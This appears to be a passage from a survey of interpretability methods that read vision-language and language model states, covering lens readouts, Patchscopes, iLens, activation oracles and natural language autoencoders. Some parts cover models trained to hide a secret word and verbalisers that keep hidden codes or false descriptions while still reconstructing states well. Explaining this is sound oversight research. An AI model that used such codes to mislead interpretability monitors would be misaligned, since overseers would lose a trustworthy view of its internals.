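A small experiment posted on an online forum provides a clearer case of a model that doesn't use readable evidence. The experimenter showed 39 pictures without a lamp to LLaVA-1.5-7B and asked whether each contained one. The model answered "yes" every time. Yet when the experimenter applied the Jacobian lens to the image positions, the words for visible objects had a median rank of 16 out of 32,000, while "lamp" had a median rank of 111. Absent objects that the question didn't mention had a median rank of 430. "Lamp" probably ranked above them because the question came before the picture, so the image positions could attend to it. The logit lens also ranked visible objects well above absent ones.

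The model also answered "yes" to all 39 questions about objects that were there. But when it had to choose between two objects, such as a lamp and a dog, it chose correctly 38 times out of 39 with the options in one order and 37 times in the other. The visual evidence apparently decided these choices but had no effect on the yes-or-no answers, so whether evidence is used depends on the question. In the yes-or-no questions, the preference for "yes" at the answer position grew in almost the same way for present and absent objects, as it would if the middle layers favoured "yes" regardless of the picture.

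The experimenter also swapped the lens's directions for "dog" and "cat" inside the model. When the swap was strong enough, the model described a Dalmatian as a cat with black and white spots, while swapping the directions for two unrelated words changed nothing. So these readable directions can influence a description, even though the yes-or-no answer doesn't reflect what is readable. The exact ranks are less certain because the experiment covered one model and 13 kinds of object.

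### Does a model need a name for what it compares?

In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a general reason why models leave visual evidence unused. They argue that a model compares names for what it sees when it has them, and otherwise relies on brittle and often invented descriptions.

They tested this with three kinds of matching task, each with four options. In photographs of objects, some points had familiar names, such as a bicycle's pedal, and others didn't, such as the joint between two tubes of the frame. The face task used celebrities and computer-generated faces, and the shape task used squiggles and common shapes such as stars. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B. The readout compares states at the marked locations, and the gap is the readout's score minus the score for the better of the model's two answers.

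| What the model matches | Direct answer | With written reasoning | Readout | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named object parts | 53.8% | 65.3% | 68.6% | 3.3 |
| Unnamed object parts | 40.3% | 47.9% | 61.6% | 13.7 |
| Known faces | 83.9% | 85.2% | 92.8% | 7.6 |
| Unknown faces | 65.7% | 63.8% | 74.1% | 8.4 |
| Known shapes | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% | 0.1 |
| Squiggles | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% | 29.0 |

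The model did better with nameable things in every task. Written reasoning made it much worse at squiggles, and in one example a smaller model chose the wrong squiggle because of an imagined "roof-like" top. For faces, though, the gap was nearly the same with and without a name.

#### Counting distinct words

Shahgir and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the patches of each shape. In Gemma 3 12B, a patch of a star decoded to unrelated words until about layer 30, then to "triangle" and "pointed", and finally to "star". A patch of a squiggle decoded to "legs". To compare two shapes, they collected the top word at each of their patches and calculated the Jaccard distance between the two sets of words, A and B:

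D = 1 − (number of words in both sets) / (number of words in either set)

If a star gives "star", "pointed" and "white", and a circle gives "circle", "round" and "white", they share one of five distinct words, so the distance D is 0.8. If two squiggles give "legs", "line", "white" and "line", "white", "black", they share two of four distinct words, so D is 0.5. On average, known shapes and faces had higher distances than unknown ones.

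Unrelated words increase the measure just as much as accurate names do. The distance was already higher for known things from layer 4 onwards, long before Gemma's words became meaningful, so the later layers are better evidence for the theory.

#### Teaching names, and teaching comparison

Fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-2B to name ten squiggles raised its accuracy at matching them from 29.0 percent to 86.0 percent when the names were ordinary words such as "anchor", and to 62.8 percent when they were random strings. The names gave the model a way to solve the task. The training also improved the readout of the model's states, so it changed what the model encoded as well as the names it could give.

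Shahgir and colleagues then trained the same model directly on matching squiggles, without names. It scored 98.7 percent on new squiggles of the same complexity. It had never seen mazes in training, but scored between 82 and 99 percent on all but the most complex ones. Yet the words at its patches were less distinct than in the model that had learned ordinary names. The model must have used the shapes to answer so accurately, even though their differences were less readable.

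#### Whether both accounts can be right

*Seen but Unsaid* disputes the claim that having a name for a shape affects how much information about it a model leaves unused. Zhaoning Zhang measured the gap between the answer-position probe's accuracy and the model's own. This gap differed by only 1.8 points between squiggles and known shapes in Qwen3-VL-8B, and by 2.8 points in Qwen3-VL-2B.

The two studies measure different gaps. Shahgir and colleagues' readout receives the location of each shape, while Zhang's probe receives only the state from which the model answers. Shahgir and colleagues also count the better of two answers, a direct one and one that allows written reasoning, where a name is especially useful. For Qwen3-VL-2B, this scoring accounts for the entire difference between known shapes and squiggles. The gap was 2.7 points for known shapes and 45.2 for squiggles, but it would have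 been 45.9 for known shapes if only direct answers had counted.

That doesn't explain the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, which answered almost perfectly on known shapes without written reasoning, leaving no room for a gap. In Zhang's version of the task, the same model was right only 63 percent of the time. Zhang used a different prompt and matched the known shapes to the squiggles in size and line thickness. Zhang warns that the two studies' accuracies aren't directly comparable.

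Both can be right about what they measured. They agree that names help, since accuracy in Zhang's experiment was also more than 20 points higher for known shapes. They disagree about whether a missing name explains why encoded information goes unused, and here Zhang's evidence is stronger because the probe and the model have the same input. It also shows that a model may not use a name it knows. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 63 percent of the time, but naming the marked shape and then finding the letter for that name should have made it right about 82 percent of the time, based on its accuracy at each step.

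Zhang's result is also limited, since its comparison of names covers only synthetic shapes in two models of one family. In the smaller model, correcting for letter preferences left a gap of 6.0 points for squiggles and none for known shapes, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Names may still have a modest effect on the gap.

Training results suggest that comparison is the more basic problem. Zhang trained only 32 attention heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, about 0.02 percent of its parameters, and the model's accuracy at matching object parts in photographs rose from 43.0 to 71.2 percent. Training random heads in the same layers raised it to 67.7 percent, so the choice of heads mattered less than practice at comparing images. Similarly, Shahgir and colleagues found that a model can learn to match shapes without names.

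### Visual evidence that never reaches the answer

*Encoded but Unused* estimates how often a model answers wrongly even though it encodes the evidence for the right answer. LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered questions about the colour, material or shape of an object in a photograph, such as the colour of a traffic light. The study counts the evidence as encoded if a probe detects both the object and the right attribute.

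The attribute probe starts from the logit lens but ignores most of the vocabulary. If the light is red, it computes a score at each of the light's patches:

s = share of the words for other colours that rank below "red"

As with the fixed list of emotions for speech, "red" can rank above the other words in this comparison even when it is far down the full vocabulary. The probe averages s over the object's patches at each layer and fits a classifier to the results. For colours in LLaVA, this gave an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.93 for an ordinary probe on the states and 0.79 for a method based on the word's highest probability. The relative ranks of a few words therefore identified the colour at least as well as the ordinary probe did.

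By this test, LLaVA encoded the evidence in 84.4 percent of its errors and Qwen in 70.0 percent. To allow for mistakes by the probe, the study derives a lower bound. Let μ be the true share of errors with the evidence encoded, m the share in which the probe finds nothing, and n the share in which it finds nothing among errors that truly lack the evidence. Those errors alone contribute n(1 − μ) to m, so

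m ≥ n(1 − μ), and therefore μ ≥ 1 − m/n

Nobody can measure n directly, so the study estimates a lower bound. It adds noise to the object and measures how often the probe then finds nothing, assuming that the true n is at least as high. The lower bound is 77.5 percent for LLaVA and 61.0 percent for Qwen.

The assumption could fail because a patch that clearly shows a banana might favour "yellow", since bananas usually are yellow, even if the model hasn't encoded this one's colour. Noise removes that clue by hiding the banana as well as its colour. The probe might then more often find nothing in noisy pictures than in errors that truly lack the evidence, and the bound would be too high.

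An intervention provides some independent support. The researchers multiplied the weight of the object's patches in the model's attention by about seven. This corrected 25.2 percent of the errors where the probe had found the evidence and 12 percent of those where it hadn't. It also made 4.7 percent of the correct answers wrong. The probe therefore identifies errors that are easier to correct, but about three quarters of the errors it identified remained. Some may need a better intervention, and in others the evidence may not be in a form the model can use.

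#### Objects missing from captions

Ko, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *PatchGate*, looked for objects that LLaVA-1.5-7B leaves out of its captions. They ran the model on the picture alone and applied the logit lens to every patch in layers 22 to 32. Each object word's score is the highest probability it reaches anywhere:

score(word) = max p(word) over all patches and these layers

Among objects that a caption left out, one visible in the image scored higher than one not in the image about 89 percent of the time. Among objects that a caption mentioned, the score separated real objects from hallucinated ones almost as well, at 88 percent.

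Ko and colleagues then used the scores during captioning, making well-supported words more likely until the model had mentioned them and poorly supported words less likely. On the AMBER benchmark, the share of visible objects that captions covered rose from 49.4 to 56.0 percent, and the share of mentioned objects that weren't in the picture fell from 7.5 to 6.6 percent. However, the share of captions with at least one such error rose from 31.4 to 34.3 percent. Coverage improved less in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 58.8 to 60.2 percent.

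An object missing from a caption isn't always a failure to use evidence, since a good short caption may leave out the sky. The method changes the output scores directly, so it doesn't show why the model omitted something, but it does show that the patches contain readable, correct information missing from the captions. Ko and colleagues' list contains only 1,560 words for objects and scenes, each a single token, so the method can't help with objects whose names take more than one token.

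### What a missing word shows

When a readout doesn't return a word, it is tempting to conclude that the state lacks the corresponding feature. How far a missing word should change that judgement depends on how often the readout misses features that are there:

odds after = odds before × P(no word | feature present) / P(no word | feature absent)

In Neo and colleagues' test on LLaVA-1.5, the logit lens failed to rank the class name first at 76.3 percent of an object's patches. Suppose the name also doesn't rank first at 99 percent of the patches that don't show the object, and that a patch is equally likely to show the object or not. Not finding the name would then lower the probability that the object is there only from 50 to about 44 percent, while finding it would raise the probability to about 96 percent. Finding a word can therefore be strong evidence that a feature is present, but failing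 to find it isn't useful evidence that the feature is absent.

A longer list of words can reveal more of what a representation encodes, but it can still miss some of it. In the lamp experiment, the visible objects had a median rank of 16, so a list of five words would have left out more than half of them. Even a trained probe can miss evidence that is present. In *Encoded but Unused*, the attention boost corrected 12 percent of the errors where the probe had found no evidence. Some of those corrections may have been luck, but others probably relied on evidence that the probe had missed.

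A missing word is informative if the same readout has reliably found the feature in known cases, with the same model, layer and kind of input. If the readout finds the feature 95 percent of the time, the missing word in the example lowers the probability that the feature is present from 50 to about 5 percent. This check requires a word to look for and labelled examples of the feature, so nobody can run it for a feature that hasn't been identified.

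## Reading a state in sentences instead of single words

A sentence can express things that a short list of words leaves out. For example, "a red cube beside a blue ball" attaches each colour to the right object, and "the left ear tilts about 20 degrees" gives a quantity. Several methods therefore use a language model to write a description of a state. Gemma 4's vocabulary allows about 10¹⁰⁸ different texts of 20 tokens, too many for any method to compare the state with a reference vector for each one. The model has to compose the description instead, so the result also depends on facts and patterns it learned in training.

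### Patchscopes

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, insert a state into a second prompt that invites the model to describe it. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on a source prompt and copy the state h at one position and layer.
2. If a different model will write the description, convert h to that model's coordinates, for example with a fitted linear map. Otherwise leave h as it is.
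3. Write a target prompt that contains a placeholder, such as "x", and run the describing model on it up to a chosen insertion layer.
4. Replace the placeholder's state at that layer with h, run the remaining layers and let the model continue the text.

The target prompt determines the kind of description. To get a short definition, the researchers wrote three examples of a subject followed by its description, then the placeholder. To get a single word, they wrote a series of words, each repeated after an arrow, so that the model would repeat whatever the placeholder stood for. The logit lens is a special case in which h goes straight into the last layer, so only the unembedding is left to apply.

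In one example, the state came from the last token of the source prompt "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B. The state from layer 1 or 2 produced a description of Wales as a country in the United Kingdom. The state from layer 4 produced a title for female sovereigns, and the state from layer 6 produced Diana's name with the years of her birth and death. The logit lens rarely returns anything useful from such early layers.

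However, the state at layer 6 may contain just enough to identify Diana, with the later layers supplying those years from memory. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that computation after the insertion can add information. The method therefore shows what a model can work out from a state, which may be more than the state contains. If a visual token represents a banana but not its colour, the model could still write "a ripe yellow banana", even if the banana in the picture is blue.

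Patchscopes was significantly better than linear probes on six of 12 kinds of fact. For the chief executive of a company, it found the answer 47.8 percent of the time, compared with 5.0 percent for the probe. But the scoring favoured Patchscopes, which could try every insertion layer and succeeded if any of the resulting texts contained the answer, while the probe had one guess. Half of the kinds of fact also had fewer than 40 examples for training and testing the probe.

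The length of the inserted vector can also change the description. *Superscopes* (Jacobi and Niv, 2025) inserted only what one feed-forward network added to the state at "Wales", and the resulting description was "Tesla, Car Company". Lengthening the same vector changed the description to "Royalty Title of a Woman". Since visual tokens are often much longer than text tokens, anyone who applies Patchscopes to images has to choose the length carefully.

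### Running one state through the later layers alone

A description from Patchscopes can also draw on the rest of the target prompt, because the model attends to it while writing. Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *iLens*, do without a target prompt. They take a state from one position and run it through the remaining layers of the same model, without letting it attend to any other position. With v as the state entering a layer, that layer computes

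u = v + w · attention(v)

v′ = u + w · f(u)

where f is the feed-forward network. The weight w is 1 for the first 80 percent of the network's depth and then falls steadily to 0.01 at the last layer. The researchers weaken the last layers because these turn a state towards the prediction of the next token. The unembedding matrix then ranks the vocabulary as usual. If w were 0 throughout, the result would be the logit lens.

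iLens still returns single tokens. It belongs in this section because, like Patchscopes, it uses the model's later computation, though no information from other positions can enter after the chosen layer.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared it with four other readouts on five visual tasks. In each, they looked for a word at the image positions that cover an annotated object:

- the shape of an object in a computer-generated scene, such as "cube";
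- the colour of an object in the same scenes;
- the category of an object in a COCO photograph, such as "cat";
- an attribute of an object in a photograph, such as "tall" for a tree;
- the verb for an interaction, such as "hold" for a man holding a pole, at the positions of both participants.

The five text tasks tested whether a readout could recover the correct spelling of a misspelled word, the English equivalent of foreign words, the unstated middle step of a factual question, a partial result in arithmetic, or a calculation the model does while writing about something else. The table gives the share of cases with the right word among the readout's top ten, averaged over layers and tasks.

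| Input and model | Logit lens | Embedding lens | Jacobian lens | Patchscopes | iLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.1% | 4.1% | 13.3% | 25.1% | 54.7% |
| Images, Qwen3.5-9B | 23.6% | 23.5% | 38.8% | 57.5% | 60.7% |
| Images, Qwen3.5-27B | 22.9% | 3.1% | 38.5% | 31.6% | 56.7% |
| Images, InternVL3.5-8B | 33.2% | 10.3% | 38.7% | 43.5% | 63.3% |
| Images, Show-o2-7B | 15.8% | 26.5% | 47.6% | 54.4% | 79.0% |
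| Text, Qwen3.5-9B | 16.2% | 19.0% | 23.2% | 23.9% | 25.9% |
| Text, Qwen3.5-27B | 21.6% | 14.2% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 29.4% |
| Text, Qwen3-4B | 13.8% | 6.8% | 9.4% | 22.9% | 19.7% |
| Text, Gemma 3 12B | 23.0% | 0.3% | 18.5% | 19.5% | 27.9% |
| Text, OLMo 3 7B | 16.3% | 22.2% | 19.2% | 19.4% | 28.2% |

iLens came first on images in all five models, usually by a wide margin. Its lead on text was smaller, and Patchscopes beat it in Qwen3-4B. The advantage on images was largest in the early layers, which suggests that early visual states contain information that later layers can turn into words but that a single linear map to the vocabulary misses.

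In Qwen3-VL-8B, iLens scored 77.6 percent on shapes, 77.1 on categories, 59.3 on colours, 40.4 on attributes and 18.9 on interactions. Even a correct word for an interaction, such as "hold", doesn't show who is holding what. None of the visual tasks covered spatial relations such as "left of".

The absolute scores are probably too high. A word counted if it was in the top ten at any one of the object's positions, so a large object had many chances. The researchers also didn't report how often a word appeared at objects it doesn't fit. This omission matters most for the computer-generated scenes, which contain only three shapes, because a readout that listed "cube", "sphere" and "cylinder" everywhere would get a perfect score. The instruction to describe shapes and colours came before the image, so the image positions could attend to it, which may have made such words more likely.

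The later layers may also add information that the state doesn't contain. If a state represents a tree, they might supply "green" from general knowledge. That can't explain the colour results, because colour and shape are unrelated in the computer-generated scenes, but it could explain some of the attributes. Cutting off other positions keeps out information from the picture or the prompt, but not from the model's weights.

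The comparison also doesn't test the sentences Patchscopes can generate, because Banayeeanzade and colleagues used its default prompt and scored only the next token. The Patchscopes result on text arithmetic is also suspicious. It scored 62.0, 62.0 and 61.9 percent in three different Qwen models, far above the other readouts. This may be because the prompt makes numbers likely whatever state the researchers insert.

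### Concepts of more than one token

Reading a state as a phrase is a smaller step from single words than reading it as a whole sentence. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a prompt about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", the model first has to represent the concept "black hole". The Jacobian lens ranked the fragment "black" eighth, but that fragment fits "black coffee" equally well.

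Their method, Concept Lens, first proposes candidates and then scores them. It takes high-ranking tokens from an existing lens, gives the model each one along with the source prompt, and lets it complete the phrase. To score a candidate C, it puts the phrase in a fixed prompt that continues with an unrelated sentence about Paris. The average state over that sentence, after subtracting what is common to all such prompts, gives a vector v_C. With the Jacobian lens, and after adjusting v_C to the layer under study, candidates rank by

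score(C) = cos(norm(J_l v_C), norm(J_l h))

Single tokens compete on the same scale. Because the score compares directions, a phrase doesn't rank high just because the model finds it likely.

Gong and colleagues tested 2,400 prompts in five language models. With the Jacobian lens, the right phrase was in the top ten at some middle layer for 36.6 percent of the prompts. The figure was 54.5 percent with a related lens, the R-lens, and 21.7 percent with the template lens of Gurnee and colleagues.

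The main bottleneck was proposing the right phrase. When the researchers added it to the candidates, it reached the top ten for 80.2 to 98.8 percent of the prompts, depending on the model and lens, compared with 23.1 to 61.9 percent when they didn't. Even a good scoring rule needs a good description set, because it can only rank the phrases in that set.

The source prompt also provides part of the answer. Given the right first token and the prompt, the models completed the whole phrase 89.9 percent of the time. Anyone who reads the prompt and the word "black" could guess "black hole" without seeing the state. The scoring step guards against this by comparing the guess with the state, which ordinary Patchscopes does not do.

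### Models trained to answer questions about states

A model that has never been given a state in place of a word may be bad at describing it. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a model for this task. The trained model, called an activation oracle, receives states from another copy of the model along with a question in ordinary language, such as "Is this sentiment positive?"

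The researchers put a placeholder in the question for each state. After the oracle's second layer, they add the state v to the placeholder's own state h, scaled to the same length:

h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

This removes the problem of length but also hides any information the length carried. The oracle learned from about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about the hidden instructions in a conversation, answering yes-or-no questions about texts, and predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose states it received. The last task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples.

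One test used 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The oracle could not have copied the word from the input, because the word wasn't in the prompt, and it had never trained on states from these altered models.

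The oracle was still wrong in almost four in five cases. Karvonen and colleagues say it often guesses because they didn't train it to express uncertainty. The question can also influence the answer. When Anthropic researchers trained similar oracles, rewording a question moved the scores by about 10 percent in either direction. On a test item about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

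### Whether a description reveals anything about the model

Suppose an oracle receives the states for "the United States" and correctly answers that the currency is the dollar. The states may contain the currency, or the oracle may recover the country's name from them and supply the currency from what it learned in training. In the second case, the answer reveals nothing about the model under study beyond what was already clear from that model's input.

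Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, used six kinds of fact to test whether describing a model's internal states in sentences reveals privileged information, meaning information that a researcher can learn from those states but not from the model's input and output. With Llama 3.1 8B, the trained method that activation oracles build on was right 64 percent of the time on average, and Patchscopes 38 percent. An ordinary copy of the model that saw only the text also scored 64 percent. With Ministral 8B, the text-only copy did better than both methods.

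They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the states and gave its reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama. The average across the six tasks was again 64 percent, so the benchmark can't show whether the describing model works by reconstructing the text. Such reconstruction is called text inversion, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also names it as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

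A second experiment separated the two models' knowledge. Li and colleagues trained a model on biographies of invented people, with attributes such as favourite food and sport, then gave its states to describing models that had never seen these facts. Both methods scored zero on all six attributes. When only the describing model had learned the facts, its answers still matched the biographies 12 to 50 percent of the time. Some of these could be lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values, but the highest figures are hard to explain by chance.

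Karvonen and colleagues ran their own version, in which they randomly assigned real foods, sports and countries to invented people. Their oracles for open models answered about 14 percent of the open-ended questions correctly, compared with about 5 percent for an untrained describing model. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35 percent correctly. The oracles had never seen these facts either, so some privileged information reached them. But the models themselves answered more than 80 percent of the same kind of question correctly, so the oracles recovered only a small part of what the models knew.

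The criticism applies somewhat differently to images. When a researcher wants to know what a patch's state contains, recovering part of the picture from it is a success. But the describing model may also fill in whatever usually appears with that part. Gong and colleagues point to evidence of this in text, where familiar word associations can override the information in an inserted state.

### Natural language autoencoders

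An oracle must be trained at least partly on questions with known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead test whether a second model can rebuild the state from its description, which requires no known answers.

A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both copies of the model under study. The verbaliser V receives a state h in place of a word's embedding and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor R reads only the description and produces a state. Training rewards the pair for making R(V(h)) close to h. The researchers report the share of variance explained:

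FVE = 1 − mean |h − R(V(h))|² / mean |h − h̄|²

where h̄ is the average state. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. All states have length one before this calculation, so the score only covers their directions.

The verbaliser would write nonsense if training began with this reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both parts on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude is given a piece of text but no states, and guesses what a language model would be thinking about at the end of the text. After this stage, the pair explains about 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. Reinforcement learning then raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

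The descriptions have some connection to what the model does. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the verbaliser's description mentioned a rabbit before the model had written its rhyme. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, rebuilt a state from each version, and added the difference to the model's state. With a strong enough change, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit" and mostly chose "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were odd.

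The same descriptions often contain false details. In the couplet example, the verbaliser quoted earlier lines that didn't exist. For a text about Korean historical records, it named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about names and details. False claims were still usually related to the subject.

#### Why false descriptions can work

The reward doesn't require a description to be true. Suppose that the verbaliser wrote "dog" for every cat and "cat" for every dog, and that the reconstructor learned to undo the swap. More generally, let π be any rule that exchanges descriptions one for one. A new verbaliser writes π(V(h)), and a new reconstructor reverses π before doing its work:

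R′(π(V(h))) = R(π⁻¹(π(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

The rebuilt states are exactly the same, so the variance explained is too. Only the starting summaries and a penalty for moving too far from them tie the words to their usual meanings.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French. Each change made the reconstruction only slightly worse, which is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording. But a code that consistently swaps the meanings of words could survive all three changes. If "dog" stood for a cat in the English description, "chien" could stand for a cat in the French one.

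A replication posted on an online forum shows that something similar can happen in practice. The researchers used the published code to train two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B. The first started from Claude's ordinary summaries, and the second from summaries in which Claude was told to make every statement false. After this starting stage, the first explained 0.61 of the variance and the second 0.33. By the end of training, they explained 0.70 and 0.68.

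Claude then judged the descriptions of 1,000 new texts, claim by claim. In the autoencoder that began with false summaries, 99.3 percent of the claims were implausible, meaning false as statements about the text, compared with 92.4 percent in the ordinary one. The ordinary autoencoder's share of plausible claims had fallen from 21 to 7.6 percent during reinforcement learning, while its reconstructions improved.

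Even when Claude made up the rest of a description, it nearly always quoted the text's last word correctly, and much of the reconstruction may depend on that word. An autoencoder that started with only the final paragraph of each summary, which covers the end of the text, reached 0.67. False claims about a related subject could also help, because the reconstructor can learn what kind of text usually leads to them.

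Training removed text that didn't help. When the researchers ended every starting summary with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. So the reward eliminates a falsehood repeated in every summary, because it carries no information about the state, but can preserve one that varies regularly with the state.

The replication used one small, older model and a fifth of the documents in the original set-up. The original autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 was much more accurate. According to the replication, 64 percent of that autoencoder's claims about themes were plausible, as were 28 percent of those about named people and things and 24 percent of those about other details. Yet it explained only 0.61 of the variance, less than either of the Qwen autoencoders, so the share of variance explained is a poor guide to how much of a description to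 believe.

A second forum experiment, on Qwen3.6-27B, added a reward for names and numbers that appear in the source text. The share of these details that matched the source rose from 12 to 42 percent, with almost no change in reconstruction. The descriptions became more accurate, but partly because the verbaliser was rewarded for repeating the input, which a researcher already has.

#### Repeated claims and outside evidence

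Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at several nearby tokens, and confirming important claims by other methods. Their paper came out before the replication, but this advice addresses part of the problem. When they compared the descriptions at the last ten tokens of a text, the claims that recurred were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims also damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

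They followed their own advice when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and replacing "vodka" with "champagne" still produced an answer in Russian. The descriptions suggested where to look, and the researchers eventually found evidence in the training data, which included translated English prompts paired with answers in the original language.

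Repetition alone is weaker support. A verbaliser could systematically make the same false claim at every token, and the replication didn't test whether recurring claims were more reliable in its autoencoders. The developers could also check only claims about the input text. They can't check claims about the model's beliefs in the same way, and a verbaliser that correctly identifies a text's topic may still be wrong about those beliefs.

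### Which states the methods have described

Nearly all of this evidence comes from text.

| Method | What it returns | Extra training or fitting | States tested in these studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | Free text | None within one model | Text; images only for single tokens |
| iLens | Ranked tokens | None | Text and images |
| Concept Lens | Ranked words and phrases | A fitted lens and a light calibration | Text |
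| Activation oracles | Answers to questions | About a million examples | Text |
| Natural language autoencoders | Descriptions of several sentences | Starting summaries and reinforcement learning | Text |

None of these studies tested audio or robot action states. The methods that produce whole sentences also have no results on image states, so we don't know whether their sentences would match attributes to the right objects or describe an ear's angle correctly.

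The main obstacles differ between methods. An activation oracle learns partly by predicting the text around a state, but an image patch is surrounded by other patches. An autoencoder could in principle learn from image states directly, though someone would have to supply starting descriptions of individual patches. It would also be slow, because at 500 tokens per description, the 576 patches of one LLaVA-1.5 image would take 288,000 tokens.

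An explained variance of 0.7 may be far too low for robots, since OpenVLA failed even with Jin and colleagues' much more accurate reconstructions. A description could capture the general movement but lose the small differences that determine which action token the model selects.

An easy control with pictures is to show the model the same banana in yellow and in blue, and ask for a description of the same patches each time. If both descriptions mention a yellow banana, the colour probably comes from the describing model. If the description changes with the picture, the information must have come through the state, provided the describing model received nothing else from the image.

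## What it means for a feature to have no name

A method that writes sentences can produce almost any description, so it doesn't need a single vocabulary entry that matches the feature. Some features may still lack a name in a stronger sense. A feature is nameable if a reader can learn a word or phrase for it and then apply that word or phrase correctly to new cases. A feature can fail this test for different reasons.

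### Four kinds of namelessness

The feature for "prompt injection" lacks a name only in readouts that return single tokens, such as the Jacobian lens, which splits the phrase into two entries. A reader who knows the English phrase can recognize other documents that contain hidden instructions.

Words only approximate a quantity, such as the tilt of the cat's ear or the pitch of a voice. "23 degrees to the left" is more precise than "left", and someone with a protractor could apply it to a new picture, but it needs a unit, which the model's state may not use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) reports Christopher Peacocke's similar point about people, that we see something as a definite distance away without seeing that distance in inches or centimetres. It also explains Fred Dretske's distinction between carrying information in digital and analog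 form. The word "left" carries the fact that an ear tilts left in digital form, because it carries no further information about the ear. A state that encodes the angle carries the same fact in analog form, because it also carries how far the ear tilts.

Some things are easy to recognise but hard to describe. Most people can find a friend's face in a crowd, but they couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. A particular shade of red is also hard to describe. A paint code would identify it exactly, but few readers could pick out the shade from the code alone.

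The hardest case is a distinction that people don't yet draw. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo surprised both Lee Sedol and the commentators with move 37 of its second game against him. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, suggest that the program had recognised a general pattern that people have yet to understand. If so, a name alone wouldn't help, because readers would lack the concept it refers to. *Concept frustration* (2026) adds that a concept derived from a machine can relate familiar concepts in ways that contradict what people expect. People might then have to revise some old concepts as well as learn a new one.

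### Whether "that shade" is already a concept

Philosophers have debated the example of shades for decades because it bears on whether people can perceive things they have no concepts for. In 1982 Gareth Evans questioned whether anyone has as many colour concepts as there are shades they can tell apart. Suppose a person sees that two red paint chips differ slightly. An expert might call them red-27 and red-29, but this person has only the concept "red" for both. The argument from fineness of grain is that experience seems to represent more than the person's concepts can, because the two experiences differ while the concept stays the same.

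John McDowell replied that the person does have a concept for each chip, namely "that shade". Someone who has never heard of teal can still look at a teal dress and think of it as "this colour". On this view, going from seeing a colour to saying "red" would replace a precise concept with a vague one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several objections to McDowell's account of "that shade" as a concept. McDowell treats the concept as an ability to recognise the shade, so it has to last after the person looks away. Yet people can distinguish shades side by side that they couldn't identify again a moment later. Some of McDowell's defenders therefore weaken or drop the recognition requirement, while critics insist that nothing counts as a concept without it. Another objection is that a person has to see the shade before pointing to it, so the pointing can't be what gives the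 experience its content. A third is that if someone hallucinates a shade that exists nowhere, "that shade" has nothing to refer to.

In *Fineness of grain and the hylomorphism of experience*, Settegast (2023) defends McDowell but acknowledges that philosophers widely consider his reply inadequate. Even if the reply works, it shows only that people have a concept available for each shade they see, not that seeing the shade depends on having the concept. Similarly, a researcher who can label every state of a model afterwards hasn't shown that the model works with those labels. Qwen3-VL-2B learned to match squiggles without names.

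The debate also differs from the problem of machine features because it is about which concepts the perceiver has, whereas with a machine feature the researcher may lack the concept. David Marr's theory of vision, for example, describes early visual processing in terms of "zero-crossings", a concept that scientists have named but that most people who can see have never heard of.

### Pointing at a machine feature

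McDowell's idea suggests that a researcher might simply point to "that feature" without describing it. One way to point is to give the feature's direction at a given layer, which is a list of numbers whose inner product with any state measures how strongly the feature is present. A computer can store the list exactly and use it years later, so the objection about memory doesn't apply. But it is the computer that recognises the feature, and a researcher who has only the list can't tell whether the feature responds to broccoli or to the upper left of the picture.

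The alternative is to show examples of the feature, such as the image patches that score highest on it. Kitano and colleagues did this to interpret the axes they found by component analysis. A person then has to recognise the feature, and the objection about memory applies again. If the viewer can sort new patches correctly, they have learned the feature from the examples, and any agreed word can serve as its name. If they can't, they haven't identified the feature the researcher was pointing to.

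The objection about order applies to both methods. Someone must isolate a direction from all the others in the state before pointing to it, so pointing can't replace the search for features. The objection about hallucination applies only to examples. If no real picture strongly activates a direction, a researcher has nothing to show a viewer but can still define the direction by writing down its numbers.

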